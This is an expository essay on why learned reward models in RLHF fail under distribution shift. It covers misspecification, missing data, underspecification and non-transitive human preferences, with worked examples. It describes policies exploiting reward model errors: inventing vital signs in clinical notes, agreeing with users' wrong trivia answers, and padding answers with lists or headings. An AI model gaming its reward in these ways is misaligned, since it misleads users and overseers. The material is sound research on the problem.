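For a guarantee to hold, the approximation error has to shrink exponentially as the divergence grows. If errors fall only gradually with model size, as one would expect, a larger reward model can provide a guarantee for moderate optimisation but not for heavy optimisation.

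These figures are probably too pessimistic, because ratios between individual texts can exaggerate the shift. If a policy starts to favour one of a thousand equivalent phrasings of an answer, the density ratio of that phrasing may be huge, even though a good reward model scores all the phrasings alike. When the reward model's errors depend only on certain features of a response, the ratio that matters is how much more common those features have become. But nobody knows in advance which features these are, and optimisation tends to find the ones that the reward model gets wrong.

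*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a worst-case limit on how well any method of choosing responses can do with an imperfect reward model. The limit depends on the reward model's error and on how well the starting policy covers the good responses.

### Avoiding the amplification

Since the class contains f̄, a better way of fitting might find it. Amortila and colleagues propose one called disagreement-based regression. It compares each function in the class with every other, but only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, which should be 3ε or more. On those inputs, it measures how much the first function's squared error exceeds the other's. It then selects the function whose largest excess over any other is smallest.

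In the two-function example, the threshold is 0.15. On the common 99% of inputs, the predictions are 0.50 and 0.55. They differ by less than the threshold, so the method ignores these inputs, and the badly wrong function gains nothing from its many tiny advantages. On the rare 1%, the predictions are 0.99 and 0.55, and f̄ fits much better. The method ignores small differences because those of about ε don't show which function is closer to f̄, so they shouldn't add up and outweigh a large error.

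With unlimited data, the method's squared error in use is at most 17ε², whatever the density ratio. For ε = 0.05 that is 0.0425, well above ε² = 0.0025 but far below 0.25. The method doesn't need to know the distribution in use. With limited data, the bound has another term proportional to C/n, as in ordinary training, so a large shift still requires more examples.

Simpler remedies are less reliable. One existing method mixes the two functions in whatever proportion best fits the training data. When their training errors tie, it averages them equally, and its squared error in use is 0.076, about 30 times that of f̄. Choosing the function with the smallest worst-case error on the training labels would pick f̄ here, but Amortila and colleagues use a different example to show that noisy labels can make this rule choose the wrong function. If the true probability of a "yes" is 1/4 and the class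 contains the predictions 1/4 and 1/2, the rule picks 1/2, because 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from a label of 0 or 1. The same problem can arise with human preference labels, which have this kind of noise.

Disagreement-based regression is not yet practical for reward models. Amortila and colleagues prove their guarantee for finite function classes and see no efficient way to carry out the search. However, the method shows that amplification comes from minimising average loss, not from a lack of information in the data.

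The guarantee also requires some function in the class to be close to the truth everywhere. If the class is close only on average over the training distribution, no method that must choose a member of the class can avoid amplification, because every member may be badly wrong on the same rare inputs. This weakens a common kind of evidence for the scale argument, that larger reward models have lower held-out loss. A model with lower held-out loss is closer to the truth on average on responses like those in its training data, but it may be no closer on the rare responses that optimisation will favour.

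### The domain adaptation bound

An older line of theory reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers, such as a reward model that predicts which of two responses wins. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on the error of a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, and used on another, the target. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets it out, the target error of any classifier h in the class is at most the sum of three terms:

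source error of h + divergence + best joint error.

The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class, h*, can achieve. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The divergence is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs.

The bound follows from combining three facts. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

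If the class contains the true rule and the labels have no noise, the best joint error is zero, and with unlimited data the fitted classifier's source error is also zero, which leaves only the divergence in the bound. The divergence remains because the bound has to hold for every classifier in the class, not only the fitted one. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the classical result that shift does no lasting harm to a well-specified model.

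Suppose an answer is acceptable if it is shorter than some cutoff, and the class contains every possible cutoff. Source answers are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words and target answers between 100 and 300. If the true cutoff is 150 words, unlimited source data determine it exactly, so the target error is zero. The divergence is still 0.5, because the cutoffs 200 and 300 give the same labels to all source answers but different labels to half of the target answers. The bound therefore allows a target error of 50%.

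The divergence term is sometimes needed. If the true cutoff is 250 words, every source answer is acceptable, so every cutoff of 200 or more fits the data perfectly. A model fitted with a cutoff of 200 is wrong on a quarter of the target answers, even though the class is well-specified. The divergence term allows for this error, which the classical result rules out by assuming that the training data identify the function.

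A larger class of classifiers tends to lower the best joint error, because it is more likely to contain one that works on both distributions. It may also raise the divergence, and cannot lower it, because it contains more pairs of classifiers that might agree on the source and disagree on the target. The scale argument concerns only the best joint error.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that neither term can be dropped. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports two of these impossibility results, both under covariate shift. If the best joint error is small but the divergence is not, the learner's target error can exceed one half with a probability above one half. The same can happen if the divergence is small but no classifier works well on both distributions. These are again worst-case results, which show that the learner fails on some problems but not that it fails on most.

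A developer with a very large reward model and only old comparisons is close to the case with a small joint error. The labellers' standards haven't changed, and the class contains a reward model that would work for both the old and new policies, but the old comparisons may not be enough to find it. Some methods use the bound to train a network whose internal features look alike for source and target inputs, which reduces the measured divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that making the inputs look similar cannot create labels where the source has no information.

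## The case that missing data does the harm

A reward model can be badly wrong about new responses even if its model class contains the true reward function, because its training data may include nothing like them. Researchers who blame missing data accept the classical result but doubt that its conditions hold in practice. Real data sets are finite, and they have the fewest examples of the kinds of responses an optimised policy produces.

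### Functions the data can't tell apart

In the example with inputs 0, 1 and 2, the class of quadratics recovered the true function x², but without data at 2 its predictions there could be anything. The larger class of cubics also contains x² and has the same problem at input 3, even with data at all three of the other inputs. For any number c, the cubic

x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through the true values at 0, 1 and 2, because the added term is zero at all three. At 3 the truth is 9 and the cubic gives 9 + 6c, so its error there is 6c, which can be any size. All these cubics have the same training loss. They also have the same loss on held-out examples at 0, 1 and 2, however many the developer collects.

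Usually the data are scarce rather than absent. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with label noise of variance σ², and on average only one has input 3. A cubic can pass through the average label at each of the four inputs, so its squared error at 3 is about σ², the noise variance of a single label. A quadratic fitted only to the other inputs, with the same probabilities as before, has a squared error at 3 of about 0.11σ². The quadratic does better because it extrapolates from inputs with plenty of data, but this works only because the true function happens to be quadratic.

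In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume that the true reward and the reward model are both weighted sums of the same fixed features, so the model is not misspecified. If the features in the data don't span the whole feature space, no method can identify the true weights exactly. Li and colleagues expect this to be common, since a limited set of prompts leaves many directions unexplored. They also prove that a policy can do well even when some weights are unidentified. Its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, provided that the part of any response's features outside the covered directions shrinks as the data grow. An unidentified weight therefore does harm only if the policy's responses vary along the corresponding direction.

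### What thin data cost

Ge and colleagues work out the cost of a shift when the data do identify the function. Their result uses the Fisher information, a matrix that records how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Let I_S be this matrix for the training inputs and I_T the matrix for the inputs in use. With enough examples, the extra loss of the ordinary maximum likelihood fit in use is at most of the order of

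Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S⁻¹ reflects how uncertain the estimated parameters are, and I_T how much errors in them matter in use.

They also prove that no method using the same labelled data can do better than the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, in the worst case over true parameters near a given point. Shimodaira had shown only that no weighted fit does better than the unweighted one, and only for very large samples.

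The shift can do harm even when the method is optimal, as an example with two features shows. In linear regression with mean-zero features and noise of variance 1, the Fisher information is the features' covariance matrix. Suppose the training answers vary a lot in length but hardly at all in formatting, and the optimised policy's answers do the reverse.

| Feature | Variance in training | Variance in use | Contribution to the trace |
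|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Formatting | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

If the two features are uncorrelated, the trace is about 100, compared with 2 without a shift. The error in use is 50 times as large, and the developer would need 50 times as many examples to bring it back down. Maximum likelihood is the best available method in both cases.

With many features, the error can be large even for a sizeable data set. For example, with 10,000 examples and 1,000 features, half of them like length and half like formatting, the exact formula that Tripuraneni and colleagues give for linear regression yields an error in use of 5.6 times the variance of the label noise, compared with 0.11 times without the shift.

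A policy can also move a feature's mean without changing its variance. If the training features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the policy moves their means by a vector α, the trace becomes d + ‖α‖², where d is the number of features. Moving the means of 100 features by three standard deviations each raises the trace from 100 to 1,000.

Ge and colleagues find much the same for logistic regression, which is closer to how developers fit reward models. In their example, the inputs move a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the labels, and the trace still grows like d + r². With finite data, the fitted model puts a small accidental weight on that direction, and the resulting error grows with distance. Suppose the number of headings in an answer doesn't affect its quality. A reward model fitted to finite data will still give headings a small positive or negative weight. If the weight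 is positive, a policy can keep raising its score by adding headings.

The theorem requires the training data to carry some information about every parameter. In the cubic example they carry none about c, so I_S has no inverse and the error has no limit.

### How optimisation finds the gaps

These bounds average the error over a fixed distribution of inputs, but an optimiser searches for inputs with high scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show how much difference this makes in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of known features and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward model is well-specified.

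Their example has four responses, A to D. The true weight is −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. A third feature is zero for all four responses, so it doesn't affect the scores. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True score | Estimated score if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
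| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C is better than B by a full point, but B still has a 27% chance of winning their single comparison. If B wins, the fit gives the first feature the largest positive weight allowed, which produces the estimates in the last column when n is large. A policy that maximises the estimated score then picks A and loses a full point compared with D. Averaged over both outcomes of the comparison, the loss is about 0.27 for large n. Zhu and colleagues prove that this average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

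Yet they also prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones, using a distance that counts errors more in directions where the compared responses differ more. The first feature differs in only one of the n comparisons, so although its weight is wrong by about 2.4, the squared error counts for only about 5.6/n. The distance therefore goes to zero as n grows, even though the error in that weight does not shrink. This does not contradict the classical result, which assumes a fixed training distribution, whereas here the share of comparisons between B and C shrinks as n grows.

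A pessimistic policy avoids the mistake by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimated score. A's score relative to C depends on the first weight, which is estimated from a single comparison, so A's margin stays large for any n. D's score relative to C depends only on the second weight, which all the comparisons between A and B help to estimate. D's margin therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and with enough data the pessimistic policy picks D. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's loss also shrinks like 1/√n.

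D never appears in any comparison, so its density ratio would be infinite. The data need to cover the features that separate good responses from bad ones, which they can do without containing the good responses themselves.

The guarantee applies to linear scores with known features. For nonlinear scores, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and their pessimistic method may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest that the usual penalty on KL divergence has a similar effect. The penalty is a crude substitute because it limits real improvements as well as apparent ones.

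Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given training distribution that covers every response, a low enough average error guarantees that the optimised policy is nearly as good as the best one. But for any fixed level of average error, some training distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a poor policy. As in misspecification amplification, a large error on very rare responses adds little to the average. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem in general.

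### Labels in the wrong place

If missing data does the harm, it should matter a great deal which responses a developer has labelled. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) test this with a theoretical analysis and two experiments in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They prompt a language model to score outputs, correct this judge with a limited number of labels, and then optimise a policy against it.

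Their theoretical model has one good output, with a true score of 0, and K bad ones, each with a true score of −1. The judge gives the good output 0 and the bad ones a positive score γ. The starting policy produces a bad output with probability ε, spread evenly over the K kinds. The judge looks accurate on typical outputs, with a mean squared error of 0.004 when γ = 1 and ε = 0.001. After correction, the reward equals the true score on every labelled output and the judge's score on all others. The corrected reward can therefore take any value on a labelled output, so it cannot be misspecified.

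Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad output, which together make up 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs (ε = 0.001). Labelling about 49,900 ordinary outputs from that policy still fails with a probability of at least 99%. Only about 50 of the labelled outputs are bad, and because some kinds come up more than once, roughly 61 of the 100 kinds never get a label. Suppose optimisation then multiplies the odds of an overrated output, relative to the good one, by 999, the minimum the theorem allows. Bad outputs rise from 0.1% to about 38% of the policy's outputs, and stronger optimisation pushes that share towards 100%.

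About 1,900 labels are enough to cover every kind of bad output with a probability of 99% if the outputs to label are chosen better. To choose them, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider all reward functions close to the judge's. For each output, they find the highest probability it could have after optimisation against any of these functions. They scale these probabilities to add up to 1, which gives what they call the envelope distribution, and label outputs sampled from it. Outputs that are rare now but could become common are much more likely to be labelled this way than in an ordinary sample.

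In this model, a label on one bad output changes nothing about the other 99. A trained reward model might need fewer labels, because it could learn from a few examples what the bad outputs have in common. The experiment on clinical notes allows this kind of generalisation. A small language model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. A stronger language model, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and another language model used those labels to rewrite the judge's scoring instructions. The researchers then trained the note writer against the revised judge.

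| After 128 training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight notes from the starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight notes from the envelope distribution | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both cases used the same number of labels, so the difference must come from which notes were labeled. The better-placed labels mainly prevented damage, since quality hardly rose above its starting level.

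The other experiment is closer to the theoretical model. A language model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and before optimisation it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary answers, the rate after optimisation was still above 33%. With 256 labels on answers from the envelope distribution, it was 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope distribution and more than 14,000 from the starting policy.

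In the trivia experiment, the corrected reward could match the truth on every answer, so missing labels account for all of the remaining harm. The clinical experiment is weaker evidence because the better-placed notes also came from a distribution closer to the one in use. Such data can help a misspecified model too, as the three-part breakdown of the error showed.

### Same data, different reward models

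If the training data leave some scores undetermined, reward models that fit the data equally well should disagree on unfamiliar responses. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes it as a general pattern in which models trained with different random seeds perform alike on familiar data but vary widely on unfamiliar data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for it in reward models. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. From each language model they then trained five reward models for each task, again varying only the seed. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest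 summarisation reward models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The agreement broke down under optimisation. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models built on a different pretrained model scored that response much lower than the first model did. This gap persisted in larger models. At every size, two reward models with different pretraining chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since the top responses could be equally good. Reinforcement learning also made the reward models disagree more about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

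Disagreement can be large even when the reward models share most of their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten separate output heads on one frozen language model with the same data. The ten scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Constant differences between the models' scores, which have no effect on comparisons, explained only part of the variation.

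An obvious remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble and distrust responses on which they disagree. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports a success in a small simulated environment. Single reward networks accidentally gave very high scores to some states outside the training data, and new policies trained on those scores failed. An ensemble of five networks eliminated the failures, because when one network accidentally gave a state a high score, the other four rarely did the same.

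The mistakes of language reward models overlap more. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), the ensemble members all started from one pretrained model and differed in their final layers and samples of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the results as negative and suggest that the shared pretraining may be the reason. Their own experiments support this explanation. They used a larger reward model to judge best-of-N responses on summarisation. Responses chosen by an average single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

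Some errors remained even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately. In one preference data set, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. With another ensemble, summaries doubled in length. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors. Disagreement between reward models is good evidence that the data do not determine a score, but the models may agree only because they all extrapolate in the same way.

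Design choices can matter as much as seeds. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same data, with the same loss and from the same language model. An explicit reward model has an added output layer that returns the score, as in the work on summarisation. An implicit one has no added layer. Its score is

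β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the trained language model, π₀ is the language model before training and β is a constant. The score is high if training has made the response more probable.

In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models both learned, with 100% accuracy, to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, explicit models still scored 100%, but implicit ones scored about 2%, so they almost always preferred the wrong response. On a large general data set, neither kind was consistently better. The table gives averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

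| Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues explain the failure on paraphrases with a theorem about a simple case, in which each response is a single token (a word or part of a word) and training changes only the network's last layer. Implicit and explicit models both fit the training data perfectly. The last layer of an implicit model has separate parameters for each token, and training never changes which of two unseen tokens scores higher, so its accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%. An explicit model scores a response by its internal representation, so it can rank unseen tokens correctly if words with similar meanings have similar representations.

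The implicit model's separate parameters would let it rank many unseen tokens correctly, but no training example determines how it should rank them. This is an identification failure like the one with cubics, and adding parameters would not fix it.

### When training prefers the wrong fit

Someone who blames misspecification can reply that the damage comes from how training selects among functions that fit the training data equally well. If training consistently produces a function that is wrong on the new inputs, the effect is the same as if the model class did not contain the true function.

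The cubics can illustrate this. Suppose a developer adds a small penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients and shrinks it towards zero as the data grow. Because the data don't identify the function, the penalty still has an effect, and the fit converges to whichever of the perfectly fitting cubics has the smallest coefficients. With data at 0, 1 and 2, that is approximately

0.21x³ + 0.36x² + 0.43x,

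which gives 10.3 at input 3, where the truth is 9. The error of 1.3 remains however many labels the developer collects at 0, 1 and 2, just as approximation error would. A prior, which makes some functions more plausible than others before any data arrive, can have the same effect.

The reply has some force for real reward models. Differences between seeds behave like estimation error, and averaging over an ensemble reduces them. But Eisenstein and colleagues found a preference for lists in every member of an ensemble. That preference comes from something the reward models share, so averaging more of them would not remove it.

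But the two problems have different remedies. Reweighting the examples at 0, 1 and 2 doesn't change the cubic, because it already passes through all three true values. One accurate label at input 3 corrects it completely, since four points determine a cubic. Reweighting changes a straight line fitted to x², but no number of labels will make the line fit all four points.

Changing which functions training favours could also correct the cubic's error, without any new label. Training that favoured the simplest polynomial that fits the data would choose x² and be right at 3. Larger reward models could have a similar advantage if pretraining on more text leads them to extrapolate more like people do, but the classical result gives no reason to expect this.

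## The case that the model of human preference is wrong at any size

If no set of scores can reproduce people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, then a reward model that uses the formula is misspecified. Neither a larger network nor more labels, wherever they are collected, can correct this.

### When scores can reproduce people's choices

Pukdee and colleagues start from the comparisons themselves instead of assuming that scores lie behind them. For a given prompt, let P(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which a beats b. Scores can reproduce the preferences if and only if each response has a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data,

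P(a, b) / P(b, a) = h(a) / h(b).

The left side is the odds that a beats b, and the score is the logarithm of h. The odds around any loop of responses must then multiply to 1, because every h cancels, so the log-odds must add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this condition is also sufficient for scores to exist.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both log-odds are about 1, so A must beat C with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. If A in fact beats C only 73% of the time, no scores fit, even though all three majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains this limitation by noting that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities but only n − 1 free differences between scores. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and nine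 free differences, however large the network is.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that always passes the test: draw the winning response from one source and the losing response independently from another. Scores then exist, and each is the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing one. Developers can do this by generating "good" and "bad" responses with separate models, but the scores then measure how the two sources differ, which may not be what people care about.

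### What training finds when no scores fit

If no set of scores fits the preferences, training still converges to a projection, the closest available fit, as in the classical argument. Here each input is a pair of responses, and Pukdee and colleagues show that the projection weights each pair by how often it appears in the comparison data.

Suppose the log-odds are +1 for A over B, +1 for B over C and +1 for C over A. They add up to 3 around the loop, so no scores fit. Xing shows that when log-odds are small, the fit is close to weighted least squares, which here minimises

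w_AB (a − b − 1)² + w_BC (b − c − 1)² + w_AC (c − a − 1)²,

where a, b and c are the scores and each w is a comparison frequency. The three gaps between log-odds and score differences must add up to 3 whatever the scores are. Least squares makes each gap proportional to 1/w, so most of the misfit falls on the pair that labellers compare least. The table sets the lowest score to zero.

| Weights for AB, BC, AC | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
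|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 1, 0.1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | C, A, B |

Only the comparison frequencies differ between the rows. Minimising the exact log loss for the second row gives steps of 0.74, close to the 0.75 from the approximation.

The policy influences these frequencies. Suppose it writes both responses in every pair. When it writes B ten times as often as A or C, the comparisons have the weights in the second row, and the reward model ranks A first. If training then leads the policy to write A ten times as often as the others, new comparisons have the weights in the third row, and the reward model ranks C first. Once the policy mostly writes C, the reward model ranks B first again. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy would help with a limited network or missing data, but here it only makes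 the policy cycle through A, C and B.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove a related result for a procedure that alternates between refitting the reward model and shifting the policy towards high scores. The reward model and policy can both stop changing only when the reward model gives the same score to all of the policy's outputs.

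### Labellers who disagree

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every labeller is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example from voting theory, in which a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

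Disagreement also causes problems when preferences don't form cycles. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any response. They prove that the fitted model then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being preferred to the other responses.

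Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the reward model ranks B first.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B is arguably the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But whether the reward model ranks A or B higher depends on whether C is in the data. If the policy stops writing C because it scores badly, new comparisons involve only A and B, and the refitted reward model puts A first even though no labeller has changed their mind.

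Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that, under mild conditions, the fit agrees with average utility if the hidden differences between people vary in the same way for every response. It may not agree if some people care much more than others. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave out the grants. The researchers prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds a similar limit. When each user provides a single comparison, every method loses some average welfare in some populations.

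One experiment used a public data set in which some labellers had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. It then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Training comparisons | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
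| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model is not given the criterion that each labeller used. But it could often predict the criterion from the prompt, so some of its mistakes on jailbreaks may come from limited data rather than the limits of a single score.

### Labellers who miss things

Xing studies labellers with limited attention. In this model, the log-odds that one response beats another are

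η + β × (difference in quality),

where β is how easily labellers notice the difference and η is a default preference, for instance for a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and there is no default preference, the reward model learns the right ranking on a different scale. If β varies, the log-odds around a loop generally don't add up to zero.

In Xing's example, A has quality 2, B has 1 and C has 0. Labellers easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are harder to notice. The table uses one of the scales that Xing considers.

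| Pair | Difference in quality | β | Log-odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks B above A, even though the majority is right on every pair. The fitted scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B's clear win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. In the least-squares approximation, A comes first only if labellers compare A with B more than twice as often as each other pair. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also finds that fitted rewards can contradict majorities when labellers compare all pairs equally often.

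Xing argues that neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind would recover the true qualities, because many combinations of quality, attention and default preference produce the same choices.

### How large the misfit is in practice

These examples show that the harm is possible, but not that it is common. Liu, Long and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings of three responses produce a majority cycle. They also prove that with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But their theorem assumes that labellers draw their rankings at random and that no response is overwhelmingly better than another, which fits a set of similar answers better than a mix of good and terrible ones. A cycle among mediocre answers also does little harm if everyone agrees that another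 answer is best.

Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of 32 language models, and the analysis gave each language model one score. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). One score per language model therefore can't fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, some of which is noise, compared with 0.16 bits for the A, B, C cycle with equal weights. The evidence for cycles is also weaker if ties count as half a win each (p = 0.06). The votes combine many prompts, so cycles among answers to a single prompt could be more or less common.

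To examine what a larger network might change, Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss (its loss above the lowest possible) into two parts. One part arises because the network's internal representation treats different responses as identical, and the other comes from preferences that no scores can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but tends to raise the second, because it exposes more cycles. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison whether the representation treats two of the responses as identical or separates all three.

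On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they found that the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. With unlimited data and the best possible fit, a richer representation can't do worse than a simpler one if it keeps every distinction the simpler one made, because the reward model could ignore the new ones. The intermediate optimum must therefore have another source, such as limited data or an imperfect fit. Their theory does imply a floor, because once the network can distinguish every response, all the remaining excess loss comes from preferences that no scores fit. This might help explain why size had no effect on subjective test sets.

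### Regret and return

Some of the best human evidence that the assumed preference model matters comes from simple games. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare short segments of play. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher return, the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. For example, suppose a car in one segment is speeding towards a wall but has lost no reward yet, while a car in another has just escaped a crash and lost a little reward for a scrape. The return model favours the first segment and the regret model favours the second.

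Fifty people learned the rules of a game about a delivery van and gave 1,812 preferences. On held-out preferences, the return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

When the researchers learned rewards from these preferences, both models led to near-optimal play with enough data, but the regret model did so more often with little data. The return model's success depended on which pairs people had compared. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the return model, and without that batch its policy did worse than random play.

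This result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the differences between the two models effectively disappear when people judge single responses, as they do in most language model training. Both models also give each segment a single number, so a network that scored whole segments could express either, and neither allows cyclic preferences.

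Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. Showing people each segment's return or regret moved their preferences towards whichever number they saw, but this requires knowing the true rewards in advance. Training people to use one of the measures also moved their preferences towards it within the same game, with ten people in each group. Training in regret improved the learned rewards, while training in return made them worse, which the researchers attribute to rewards that can't be identified from returns. In a new game, people trained in return still followed it more closely than a control group did, but people trained in regret did not follow regret more closely, which the researchers suspect was due to fatigue. A simpler change, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", produced a small but significant shift towards return.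 Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers.

### When the labels themselves change

In all the examples of shift so far, labellers would judge a given pair the same way before and after the policy changes. A separate problem arises if labellers can't judge what the new policy writes. Suppose they check short programs line by line but judge long ones by appearance, and optimisation leads the policy to write long programs. The developer wants scores that match a careful check, but only the labels on short programs match one.

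The classical result doesn't apply here, because it requires the training labels to follow the same rule as the judgements that matter when the model is used. Even with unlimited labels on long programs, a very large reward model would learn the labellers' impressions, and importance weighting wouldn't correct this.

Suppose one program is better than another by 2 points. With β = 1 it wins 88% of comparisons, but with β = 0.1 it wins only 55%. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better program with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 2 labels in the first case and 82 in the second. If labellers in the second case also have a default preference of 0.5 for the worse program because it looks tidier, the better one wins only 43% of the time, and more labels would make the reward model more certain that the worse program is better.

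Choices alone can't show whether two responses are nearly equal or just hard to tell apart, but other measurements might. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their response times carried information about the size of the difference, while choices carried almost none.

### Replies

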